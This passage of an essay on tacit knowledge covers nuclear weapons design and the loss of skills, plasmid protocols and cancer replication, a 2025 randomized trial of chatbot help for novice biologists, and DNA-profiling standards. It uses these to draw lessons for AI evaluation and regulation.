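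In 1995, the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen to the designers' knowledge. Their study, reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories and on histories of how other countries got the bomb. They neither sought nor received secret information, so the interviews covered how people design weapons but not what is inside them.

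### What the designers meant by judgement

Designers use large computer programs, called codes, to predict how a weapon will behave. The interviewees regarded every code as an approximation. They adjusted the codes to fit past tests, and they thought a prediction pretty good if it came within 25 percent of the measured yield. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Because a test mostly gave overall results, several models could fit it, and one that fitted could still be badly wrong about the next weapon.

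Designers filled the gap with judgement, which MacKenzie and Spinardi describe as a feel for what will work, which parts of a computer code to trust, and how much ageing or a change in manufacturing matters. Much of this judgement was routine. Parts picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture, and discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much. The factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which scratches mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore, one of the two American design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

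One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook, and could not. "It's too dynamic," he said.

Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Younger designers took their results to people who had been through tests, and no design went into production until colleagues had reviewed it intensively. A designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who was studying Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that the reaction to a proposal could leave men in tears. In Collins's terms, some of this knowledge was collective, because it lay in the group's habits of challenging its members as well as in individual designers'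 heads.

Many of the designers opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive for saying all this. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that the codes were enough. They found it harder to dismiss the objection that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. A simpler weapon is more forgiving, so designing one may take less judgement.

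### How later programmes fared

Wartime physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the raw material. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought in 1942 that the theoretical problems needed three experienced men and about as many younger ones. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000.

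People in later weapons programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some knew much more. If documents were enough to build one, the programmes with the best documents should have finished quickly.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen documents, but no people |
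| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | People who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a description of the American weapon, and the Soviet team decided that copying it was the safest course. When Yuli Khariton, the project's scientific leader, asked for 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that even with the description, his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

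The British had people as well as written knowledge. More than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and although they had to leave the written records behind, they wrote a manual from memory. They could list the components clearly, but none of them had worked on every part, and they often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. Early plans had allowed for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

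China had Soviet advisers for a time, but its designers remembered the weapons experts among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Iraq bought a great deal of equipment in the 1980s and searched the published literature thoroughly. International inspectors dismantled its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and the programme's main weakness turned out to be a lack of skilled people.

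Livermore is a useful comparison because it was in the same country as Los Alamos. It opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's written records but few people who had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two tests failed, and the first left the tower that held the weapon standing. Livermore had no success until 1955, although this was partly because it chose to try something new instead of copying.

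These histories don't cleanly show how much documents help compared with people. Britain had the people but took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against reading much into how long each country took, because these countries also had to produce their own raw material, with different budgets and degrees of urgency. They also concede that the first foreign tests all seem to have worked, which counts against any claim that the knowledge cannot spread without personal contact. The histories support the narrower claim that teams learned from documents what to aim for and which paths they could skip, but had to rebuild the practical skills themselves, with large staffs and much trial and error.

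### Could the weapons be uninvented?

Written knowledge lasts if enough people keep copies, but skills decay when nobody uses them. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore concluded that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if all design and production stopped for about two generations. A later government could still make them, but it would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction, because the extra time and effort might give inspectors a chance to notice the work.

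They acknowledged limits to the claim. Everyone would still know that the weapons can work, other industries would keep some of the relevant skills alive, and nobody can rule out a cruder and easier route. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea by treating disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system, of which the loss of tacit knowledge is only one part.

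MacKenzie and Spinardi thought an accidental version more likely, in which governments kept their weapons but stopped testing them. The United States had already suspended tests voluntarily for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left. Older interviewees remembered that people came to trust the codes more during the pause, even though there were no new test results to check them against. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When tests resumed, one showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated an effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons.

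### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country with limited resources could design a credible nuclear weapon from published sources alone. The result challenges the tacit-knowledge argument. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the declassified records.

The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use open literature and unclassified computing support, but nothing secret. A committee of laboratory staff oversaw the work but communicated with the physicists only in writing, because a surprised look might have told them whether they were on the right track. The managers had deliberately ruled out the personal contact with experts through which Collins's laser builders had learned.

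The physicists put in about three person-years of work over three calendar years. They produced a design that was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts, and in April 1967 it went through a "hypothetical test". They heard whether it would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran designer who had managed the project's records, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

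Wellerstein (2012), in *Weekly Document 8*, reads the report as an official finding that essentially no secrets were left in weapons design. That seems right for design on paper, and it defeats any claim that a newcomer must serve an apprenticeship with weapons designers before producing a plausible basic design. But the three never had to build anything. They assumed the factories, the reactor and the several hundred workers that a real country would have needed. The plants for the raw material would have cost an estimated $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The Soviet and British programmes had met most of their difficulties in the kind of practical work that the three skipped.

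The three were also not typical beginners. Frank told officials that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They had already spent years learning how to do research, presumably much of it from other physicists. Two reviewers at the time, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, noted that the team had picked the harder of two known approaches partly because it was more interesting, which a government in a hurry might not have allowed.

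People with long experience of real weapons judged the design. Dobson and Selden thought it credible without a test, but they had to wait for Frank to tell them they were right, and a country working alone would have had nobody like him to confirm it. Producing good work in a field may take less experience than being sure the work is good. An auditor has to be sure, usually without ever having produced such work.

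### A material nobody could make

The United States later had trouble repeating its own work. In 2000 it began to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, which required a classified material code-named Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examines the trouble that followed.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and plants, had kept few records of how Fogbank was made in the 1980s. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the production line was gone except for a small pilot plant. NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new facility early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute in case both failed.

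NNSA carried out none of these plans properly. The new facility opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 because managers had moved the money to other programmes. Managers funded more work in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected quality, but they did less of this work than planned. Managers had also dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because Fogbank had been made before and they were confident they could make it again. NNSA's review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that this assumption is often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank because it had been used in nuclear tests.

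In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix the problem in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

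The cause was a missing impurity, according to "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in a Los Alamos weapons journal. The old process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, but nobody in the 1980s had realised this. Modern methods of cleaning the ingredient removed the impurity.

Collins would call this unrecognised knowledge, and it is an extreme case. Even better records would probably not have mentioned the impurity. Bringing back a retired worker might not have helped either, because the ingredient had changed before it reached the workers. The staff solved the problem by finding out why the old process had worked.

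Sources disagree about how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. An NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that the agency had not lost its crucial skills, though he called keeping and training staff "an ongoing concern". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the audit had found terrible management but no lack of expertise. GAO did note that the facility's one-year delay in opening almost exactly matched the programme's one-year delay. But GAO also says plainly that the knowledge had been lost, and managers needed a plan for relearning the process only for that reason. In answers the Center published, NNSA said that retirements had made the task harder and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

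### What replaced the tests

The decision to stop testing was strongly influenced by a two-day meeting in Washington in May 1993. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, was not a weapons designer, but she had to decide whether the laboratories needed up to fifteen more test explosions. The laboratory directors argued for the tests and brought a full-size model of a weapon, cut in half, to help explain it to her. O'Leary had also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban, and she watched the two sides argue. Gusterson, who describes the meeting in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, interviewed ten people who were there. They disagreed about details but agreed that the directors did badly. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests, provided the laboratories received as much money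 as before.

The result was the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which began at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by 2015. It paid for supercomputers to simulate explosions, the world's most powerful laser, and underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers told Gusterson that the weapons' reliability still ultimately depended on expert judgement, and that these facilities gave scientists new ways to build and test that judgement. Young designers still served an apprenticeship, but they trained on simulations and smaller experiments.

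The laboratories also collected what they could on paper. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024) describes an archive with librarians, archivists and historians, who are digitising weapons records. According to the laboratory, the physicist Mark Chadwick and colleagues wrote 46 papers of new research on the wartime experiments for a classified journal during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a public journal printed 23 of them. Physicists could still find much to explain in the original records 75 years later.

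Formal peer review partly replaced nuclear testing as a check on the weapons. Federal law requires the head of each laboratory to assess the weapons every year and to appoint a "red team" to challenge the findings, taking account of the other laboratories' assessments. These reviews help only to the extent that the reviewers would make different mistakes. If each review misses a certain fault one time in five, two fully independent reviews would both miss it one time in 25, but two groups who learned from the same teachers and rely on similar codes might both miss it almost one time in five.

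Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer and one of the three physicists O'Leary had invited, did not accept the new arrangement. He wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies, so that nobody would need to judge the effect of changes. The case for this is strong, because it would rely less on judgement that no test can check. But Fogbank shows that identical copies can be hard to make, because a factory can repeat every step it knows about and still leave out an essential one.

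### Whether the judgement survived

When John Richter retired from Los Alamos in the late 1990s, he had designed 42 warheads that were tested. Fialka (2000) pointed out in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* that China had tested 45 in its entire history. A designer who was 35 and had ten years' training at the time of the last US test, in 1992, would be 69 in 2026. A beginner who was 25 at the time would be 59. Almost all the work now falls to people who have never compared their own predictions with a nuclear test.

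Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing knowledge, including a new approach to teaching weapons work. The effort suggests that the laboratory has not solved the problem of preserving this knowledge but is paying attention to it.

*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) offers the most detailed account of the years after testing stopped. An anthropologist at Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, wrote it after spending six years at Los Alamos. Staff there joked about being relics and dinosaurs. A senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a test if asked, and wondered how one saves "a dying culture". But the programme had proved sturdier than MacKenzie and Spinardi expected. The laboratories certified seven types of weapon every year, nobody openly challenged the results, and Congress was considering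 a new warhead that designers meant to certify without testing. The paper attributes this to the strength of the community, whose members shared an identity and a sense of purpose as well as technical skills.

That explains why confidence survived, but confidence does not always match skill, and it did not during the pause of 1958. Gusterson found designers in 2015 who were very sure of the weapons, because the codes agreed with the experiments and the designers agreed with one another. He also remembered a retired designer who had compared an inexperienced colleague with a code to a drunk driver, convinced of his own good judgement. The big laser at Livermore provided an independent check on the codes, and at first its shots fell short of the energy they had predicted. It reached its main goal, getting more energy out of a target than the laser put in, only in December 2022, ten years later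 than its former director had promised. That eventual success suggests that the scientists can learn from a failed prediction when an experiment exposes one, but they cannot run a full test of the weapons themselves to expose one there.

### Officials who could not check

The officials who accept the yearly assurances cannot reproduce the designers' reasoning, so they rely on the designers' judgement, much as aviation regulators may judge the experts when they cannot judge the technology. When Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and former staff in 1993 to discuss its future, one warned that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington.

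Gusterson was struck that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that only tests could show the weapons were reliable to saying that tests were unnecessary. New facilities and better computers may justify some of that change. But the experts changed their minds as the political situation and their budget changed, and an official who simply deferred to them would have received opposite advice before and after. O'Leary did better by making experts with different interests argue in front of her, because she could notice which side had trouble answering without knowing how to design a weapon.

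An official still needs enough knowledge to follow the work. When NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, it did not complete all the tests it had agreed with the Air Force. The Air Force's project officer was supposed to catch this, but Air Force officials told GAO that he lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do so. The Air Force objected only when most of the testing was over, and then asked for extra tests that would finish after the bombs had gone back into service. The agreed list of tests did not help until somebody who understood it compared it with the work.

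AI companies, unlike bomb designers, can test their products as often as they like, so their evaluators are unlikely to lose their skills from lack of practice. A regulator that examines a new model only once or twice a year is more likely to lose expertise, particularly if its few experienced staff leave between examinations.

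## Laboratory biology, from bench skill to courtroom standard

Biologists repeat their basic procedures far more often than anyone builds a laser or a bomb. They have printed manuals, ready-made kits and thousands of colleagues doing the same work, so written instructions have a better chance of replacing a teacher in biology than in physics. Forensic scientists went further with DNA profiling, making it a technique that lawyers without laboratory training can check.

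### A routine with many versions

Molecular biologists often need to extract plasmids, which are small rings of DNA, from bacteria. Beginners learn this procedure, called a plasmid prep, early. Jordan and Lynch (1992), in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, found that people did it differently between laboratories, and sometimes between benches. Everybody had a recipe, but people disagreed about which steps mattered. They kept some steps as rituals because the prep had worked last time.

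Keeping a ritual is sensible, because a biologist with ten doubtful steps would need at least ten extra preps to test them one at a time, and would gain only a slightly shorter recipe. But rituals complicate the case for learning by apprenticeship. The Glasgow physicists in Collins's sapphire study copied habits from their Russian visitor that turned out to matter, though a student learning the plasmid prep can just as easily copy habits that don't. Someone who learns AI testing beside one company's evaluators will presumably pick up both kinds.

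Biologists call their written instructions protocols. *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology* (Lynch, 2002) describes some that appear in widely used manuals and others that are handwritten and belong to one laboratory or technician. Biologists know that no protocol describes exactly what people do. *Instructed actions in, of and as molecular biology* (Lynch and Jordan, 1995) argues that a protocol makes sense only to someone who can already do much of what it describes, and rejects the usual assumption that instructions come first and actions simply follow from them.

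This variety does little harm, because a biologist can easily check whether a plasmid prep has worked. If the DNA is there and the next experiment succeeds, it doesn't matter whose version of the protocol the biologist followed.

### Cancer experiments that nobody could repeat from the paper

New research is harder to copy. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers, using professional laboratories and plans peer-reviewed in advance. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team could not design any of the experiments from the published paper alone and had to ask the original authors about every one. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or never replied.

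Much of what the team needed was ordinary written information. The data needed to work out how large an effect to look for were public for only four of the 193 experiments. Even after asking the original authors, the team could not get those data for 68% of the experiments. In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational, because the authors could have supplied it but had not.

Even with better plans, researchers still needed judgement at the bench. The project published only 29 of its reviewed plans. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the protocols had to change before anyone could finish the experiments (Rodgers and Collings, 2021, *What have we learned?*). The work took longer than expected and went over budget.

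The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, about a quarter of the original list. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) compared 158 effects with the original results. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the effect in the typical repeat was 85% smaller. The original results may have been exaggerated, or the new laboratories may have left out something that the first ones did without noticing. The experimenters' regress applies here too, despite the careful paperwork.

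### Novices in a laboratory with a chatbot

Collins could only observe which laboratories succeeded, but in the summer of 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site ran an experiment that randomly assigned beginners different kinds of help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks, they spent four hours a day in a Massachusetts laboratory working through five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus.

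Half of the participants could use only the internet. The other half could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters for such questions switched off. The organisers gave each participant a goal, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no teacher or protocol, and they blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask a friend. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

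The table gives the number of people who completed each task. A ratio above 1 favours the chatbot group, and an interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Chatbot and internet (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
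| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Cells, DNA assembly and virus, all three | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row shows the result that Hong and colleagues had named in advance as the main one, and it shows no benefit from the chatbots. But the whole trial had only nine successes. They calculated afterwards that, with so few, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if chatbots had doubled the odds of success.

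The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the chatbot group grew cells successfully, against 63% of the others. Even this result deserves some caution, because the researchers tested only for a benefit and did not adjust for examining several tasks.

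The internet-only group did surprisingly well at growing cells, a skill biologists usually learn beside a mentor. It requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy. More than half of the group succeeded without a teacher or a chatbot. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is the kind of ostensive knowledge Collins thought people had to pass on in person. Someone with the skill still had to make the video, but didn't have to teach each viewer individually.

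People who already had the skill were poor judges of how novices would do. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did. Their assumption for growing cells, 53%, was nearly right. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. Thirty were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. On average, they predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. An expert who writes instructions for newcomers is likely to overestimate them in the same way and leave out help they need.

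The trial shows that some beginners can learn some bench skills from public sources, and that mid-2025 chatbots helped a little at most. It cannot show how much a teacher would have added, because neither group had one. The chatbots included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added two weeks before the end. All are now well over a year old, and their makers have released several generations since.

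### Hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the trial as evidence that biology depends on manual skill that no chatbot can supply. The DNA task seemed to support them. Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 finished the task.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and traced much of the failure instead to an earlier step, which people could do entirely on a computer and about which the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

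The 41% may overstate the participants' bench skill. People who got the first step right were probably more careful than average, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with good advice. But the reanalysis does undermine the assumption that every failure beyond the written stage comes from a lack of tacit knowledge, since bad text was part of the trouble.

Rodriguez and colleagues add that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect newer models to help novices more. That seems likely, though a model that gives researchers better advice may not help a beginner do the lab work.

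Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, make a broader argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for any know-how an experiment requires, including basic skills that a student can learn, and they warn biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience to keep people safe. The cell-growing results give them some support. But their confidence comes from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and experienced people overestimated the novices in this trial.

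### Good answers to good questions

Before the trial, AI models had beaten experts at answering questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions on diagnosing problems in experiments, often with a picture attached. Götting and colleagues, who built the test, gave virologists questions matched to their specialties. The experts averaged 22% even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. According to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's researchers, o3 beat 94% of the experts.

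Participants in the trial could use the same model but did not become 94th-percentile virologists, partly because experts had written the test questions. Experts describe a problem in the right words, include the details that matter and can recognise a bad answer, whereas a beginner may not know that anything has gone wrong. Over the eight weeks, participants with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

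Beginners gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, novices with and without AI scored similarly on one long written virology exercise. Even with AI, novices were wrong more than four times in five, and in a laboratory nobody would have told them which answers were wrong.

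Newer tests are meant to be closer to biologists' everyday work. OpenAI built one in November 2026 around raw data from 100 routine tasks. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which can hide the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary work. The cancer project had run into the same problem with published papers.

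*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether AI agents can choose the next experiment. It takes 20 real decisions from the archives of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories and gives the agents the records that existed at the time. Biologists checked the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. They had missed what mattered in the records, much as Collins's laser builders had missed the importance of a wire's length. The scores are a little harsh, since a laboratory's own decision is not always the best one available.

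Working scientists tend to attribute the remaining gap to their senses and their surroundings. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), they described judging problems by sight, touch and smell. One said that AI could help plan small pieces of an experiment but not a whole one, because the plan depended on how the stations in that laboratory fitted together. Some of this knowledge could easily be written down, such as the laboratory's floor plan, which the scientist had never needed to record.

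### The defence asks how

DNA profiling began as a craft too. It reached American courts in the late 1980s, when two private companies, Lifecodes and Cellmark, did much of the testing. An analyst usually ran the crime-scene sample and the suspect's or victim's sample side by side and judged whether the dark bands they left on the same X-ray film lined up. The bands could smear or shift, so judging them took practice. Michael Lynch, Simon Cole, Ruth McNally and Kathleen Jordan describe what followed in *Truth Machine* (2008).

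In 1989 a court in the Bronx spent about twelve weeks examining a single Lifecodes result. The company said that blood on the watch of Joseph Castro, who was accused of murder, matched one of the victims. His lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, brought in scientists, including the geneticist Eric Lander, to review the company's work. The scientists found that Lifecodes had a numerical rule for when two bands matched, but its analysts had judged the match by eye, and some of the bands fell outside the rule. The company had also dismissed two extra bands as contamination without proving that they were.

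Scientists who had testified for opposing sides then met without the lawyers and agreed in a joint statement that the evidence was not good enough. The judge accepted DNA profiling in principle but kept this match out of the trial.

The analysts at Lifecodes may not have concealed anything, as nobody had ever made them explain their decisions band by band. The defence had a reason to ask, the right to see the records, and experts who could recognise a weak answer. Most defendants could not have afforded this, but other laboratories could learn from one long hearing because the arguments were public.

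### Rules, kits and tests

Crime laboratories began writing rules before the hearing ended. In late 1988 the FBI brought American and Canadian laboratories together as the Technical Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods. The group issued quality guidelines in 1989, telling laboratories to write down their procedures, run known samples alongside the evidence, keep records and check their analysts' skill. Meanwhile, scientists argued for years about how to calculate the chance that two people would match by coincidence. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, published reports on the subject in 1992 and 1996.

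The guidelines gradually became compulsory. A 1994 federal law led to national standards, which took effect in 1998. The law also required examiners in federally funded laboratories to take an outside proficiency test at least every 180 days. A 2004 law required laboratories that used the national DNA database to be accredited, which means that an outside body inspects them against a written standard.

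The technique changed at the same time, which probably helped as much as the rules did. Laboratories moved to a method based on PCR, which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA. *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (Jordan and Lynch, 1998) traced how PCR had spread through nearly all of molecular biology within a decade of its invention. The newer profiles record how many times a short piece of DNA repeats at each of a fixed set of sites. In 1997 the FBI chose 13 sites. Companies sold kits that tested them, and software read the results.

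An analyst with a clear sample from one person no longer had to decide whether two smudges lined up. The result was a list of numbers, and two competent laboratories testing the same person should get the same list. Laboratories had replaced the old skill of reading bands, which they had not managed to write down, with a method that needed less skill, which is Collins's route through a packaged device.

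Courts also began to judge the work by its records. Lynch, Cole, McNally and Jordan call this administrative objectivity. A lawyer who cannot run a DNA test can still ask who signed for a sample, whether two tubes lay open at the same time, and why a form has no date. By O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, the defence was mostly attacking how the police and their laboratory had handled the blood.

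This kind of checking can raise false alarms and miss real errors. Lynch describes defence lawyers questioning technicians about differences between the protocol and what they had done. There will always be some differences, and many are harmless. A laboratory can also complete every form and still misread the result. An auditor who relies on records needs somebody who can tell which departures matter, or some way to check the results directly.

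In a proficiency test, an organiser sends a laboratory DNA samples whose sources the organiser already knows, then checks the laboratory's answers. In a test that Californian crime laboratory directors organised in the late 1980s, Cellmark reported a match between samples from different people, an error that nobody could have discovered by reading the company's protocols.

These tests say little about any one examiner, because serious mistakes are rare. If an examiner gets a fraction e of samples wrong, the chance of a clean record over n tests is

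(1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose an examiner makes a mistake in one sample out of a hundred and takes two tests a year for ten years. The chance of no mistakes in those 20 tests is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A hundred such examiners would take 2,000 tests and make about 20 mistakes, which is enough to show a problem. Most examiners also know when they are taking a test, so they may work more carefully than usual.

DNA profiling had several advantages that other crafts lacked. The basic method changed little for years, so written standards did not quickly go out of date. Organisers could make samples with known answers, and laboratories repeated the same work thousands of times, so people could find and count mistakes. Defence lawyers had a strong incentive to look for mistakes that laboratories would rather not disclose. Plasmid preps are just as repetitive and easy to check, but nobody outside the laboratory has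 any reason to challenge one, and each laboratory has kept its own version. The cancer researchers had sceptical reviewers but no known answers to check results against. One technique in one country's courts can't show which of these conditions mattered most, but written standards for AI testing probably won't work as well without them.

### Several people in one sample

The standards worked best for clean samples from one person. As laboratories learned to get DNA profiles from smaller traces, they could test evidence from more kinds of crime, and more of that evidence contained DNA from two or more people. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, says that some of these mixtures are too difficult for even the best forensic experts to interpret.

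A small calculation shows why mixtures are harder. Everyone has two versions of each site, one from each parent. Take 13 independent sites and suppose, for simplicity, that every version in the sample makes up 15% of the copies in the population. If a clean sample shows two versions at each site, the chance that a random person has exactly those two is 2 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 4.5%. Over 13 sites,

0.045¹³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸

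Now suppose the sample is a mixture with four versions at each site. A random person fits if both of their versions are among the four, which has a chance of (4 × 0.15)², or 36%. Over 13 sites,

0.36¹³ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

That is still only about one person in 590,000. But if three people leave six versions at every site, the same calculation gives 0.81¹³, and about one person in 15 would fit by chance. The analyst also has to work out how many people contributed, which versions belong together, and whether a faint signal is real or a copying fault, so these samples require the skill that the kits had made unnecessary for simple ones.

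*NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures (MIX05 and MIX13)* (2018) describes two exercises that tested how well laboratories interpreted DNA mixtures by giving them all the same data. In 2005, 69 laboratories interpreted two-person mixtures from four mock sexual assault cases. In 2013, 108 laboratories interpreted five cases with two, three or four contributors, some of them possibly related.

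One of the 2013 cases was an imaginary bank robbery with DNA from four people. NIST gave the laboratories the profiles of three suspects, only two of whom had contributed to the mixture. Seventy-four of the 108 laboratories, or 69%, wrongly included the third. By then the national standards had been in force for 15 years, and the working group had published guidelines on interpreting mixtures in 2010.

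NIST chose a very difficult sample, so the figure does not mean that 69% of real mixture cases implicate an innocent person. NIST says in *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018) that it did not design the exercise to measure error rates, and that some laboratories skipped the review by a second analyst that a case would normally get. Still, most of a large group of laboratories gave the same wrong answer, so an outsider who asked several of them for a second opinion could easily have heard the mistake repeated.

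In a real case nobody knows the right answer, so a wrong inclusion can go unnoticed unless other evidence contradicts it. NIST presented its results at conferences, and laboratories could use them to see where their methods differed. A summary was online in 2014, but the journal paper did not appear until 2018.

Researchers have since looked for ways to measure this kind of judgement more exactly. Forensic Magazine's *Calculating Variation in Mixed DNA Samples Interpretation* describes a study that sent forensic laboratories the same raw data, settings and instructions, and received replies from 189 examiners at 55 of them. The researchers scored each examiner's interpretation against the true profiles of the people in the mixture. They concentrated on laboratories with at least five participating examiners, where they could compare colleagues who had the same training and rules. A test like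 this can show whether different people following the same written procedure reach the same answer, which inspecting the procedure alone cannot show.

Many laboratories now use software that weighs the possible combinations and calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data if the suspect contributed) / P(data if an unknown person contributed instead)

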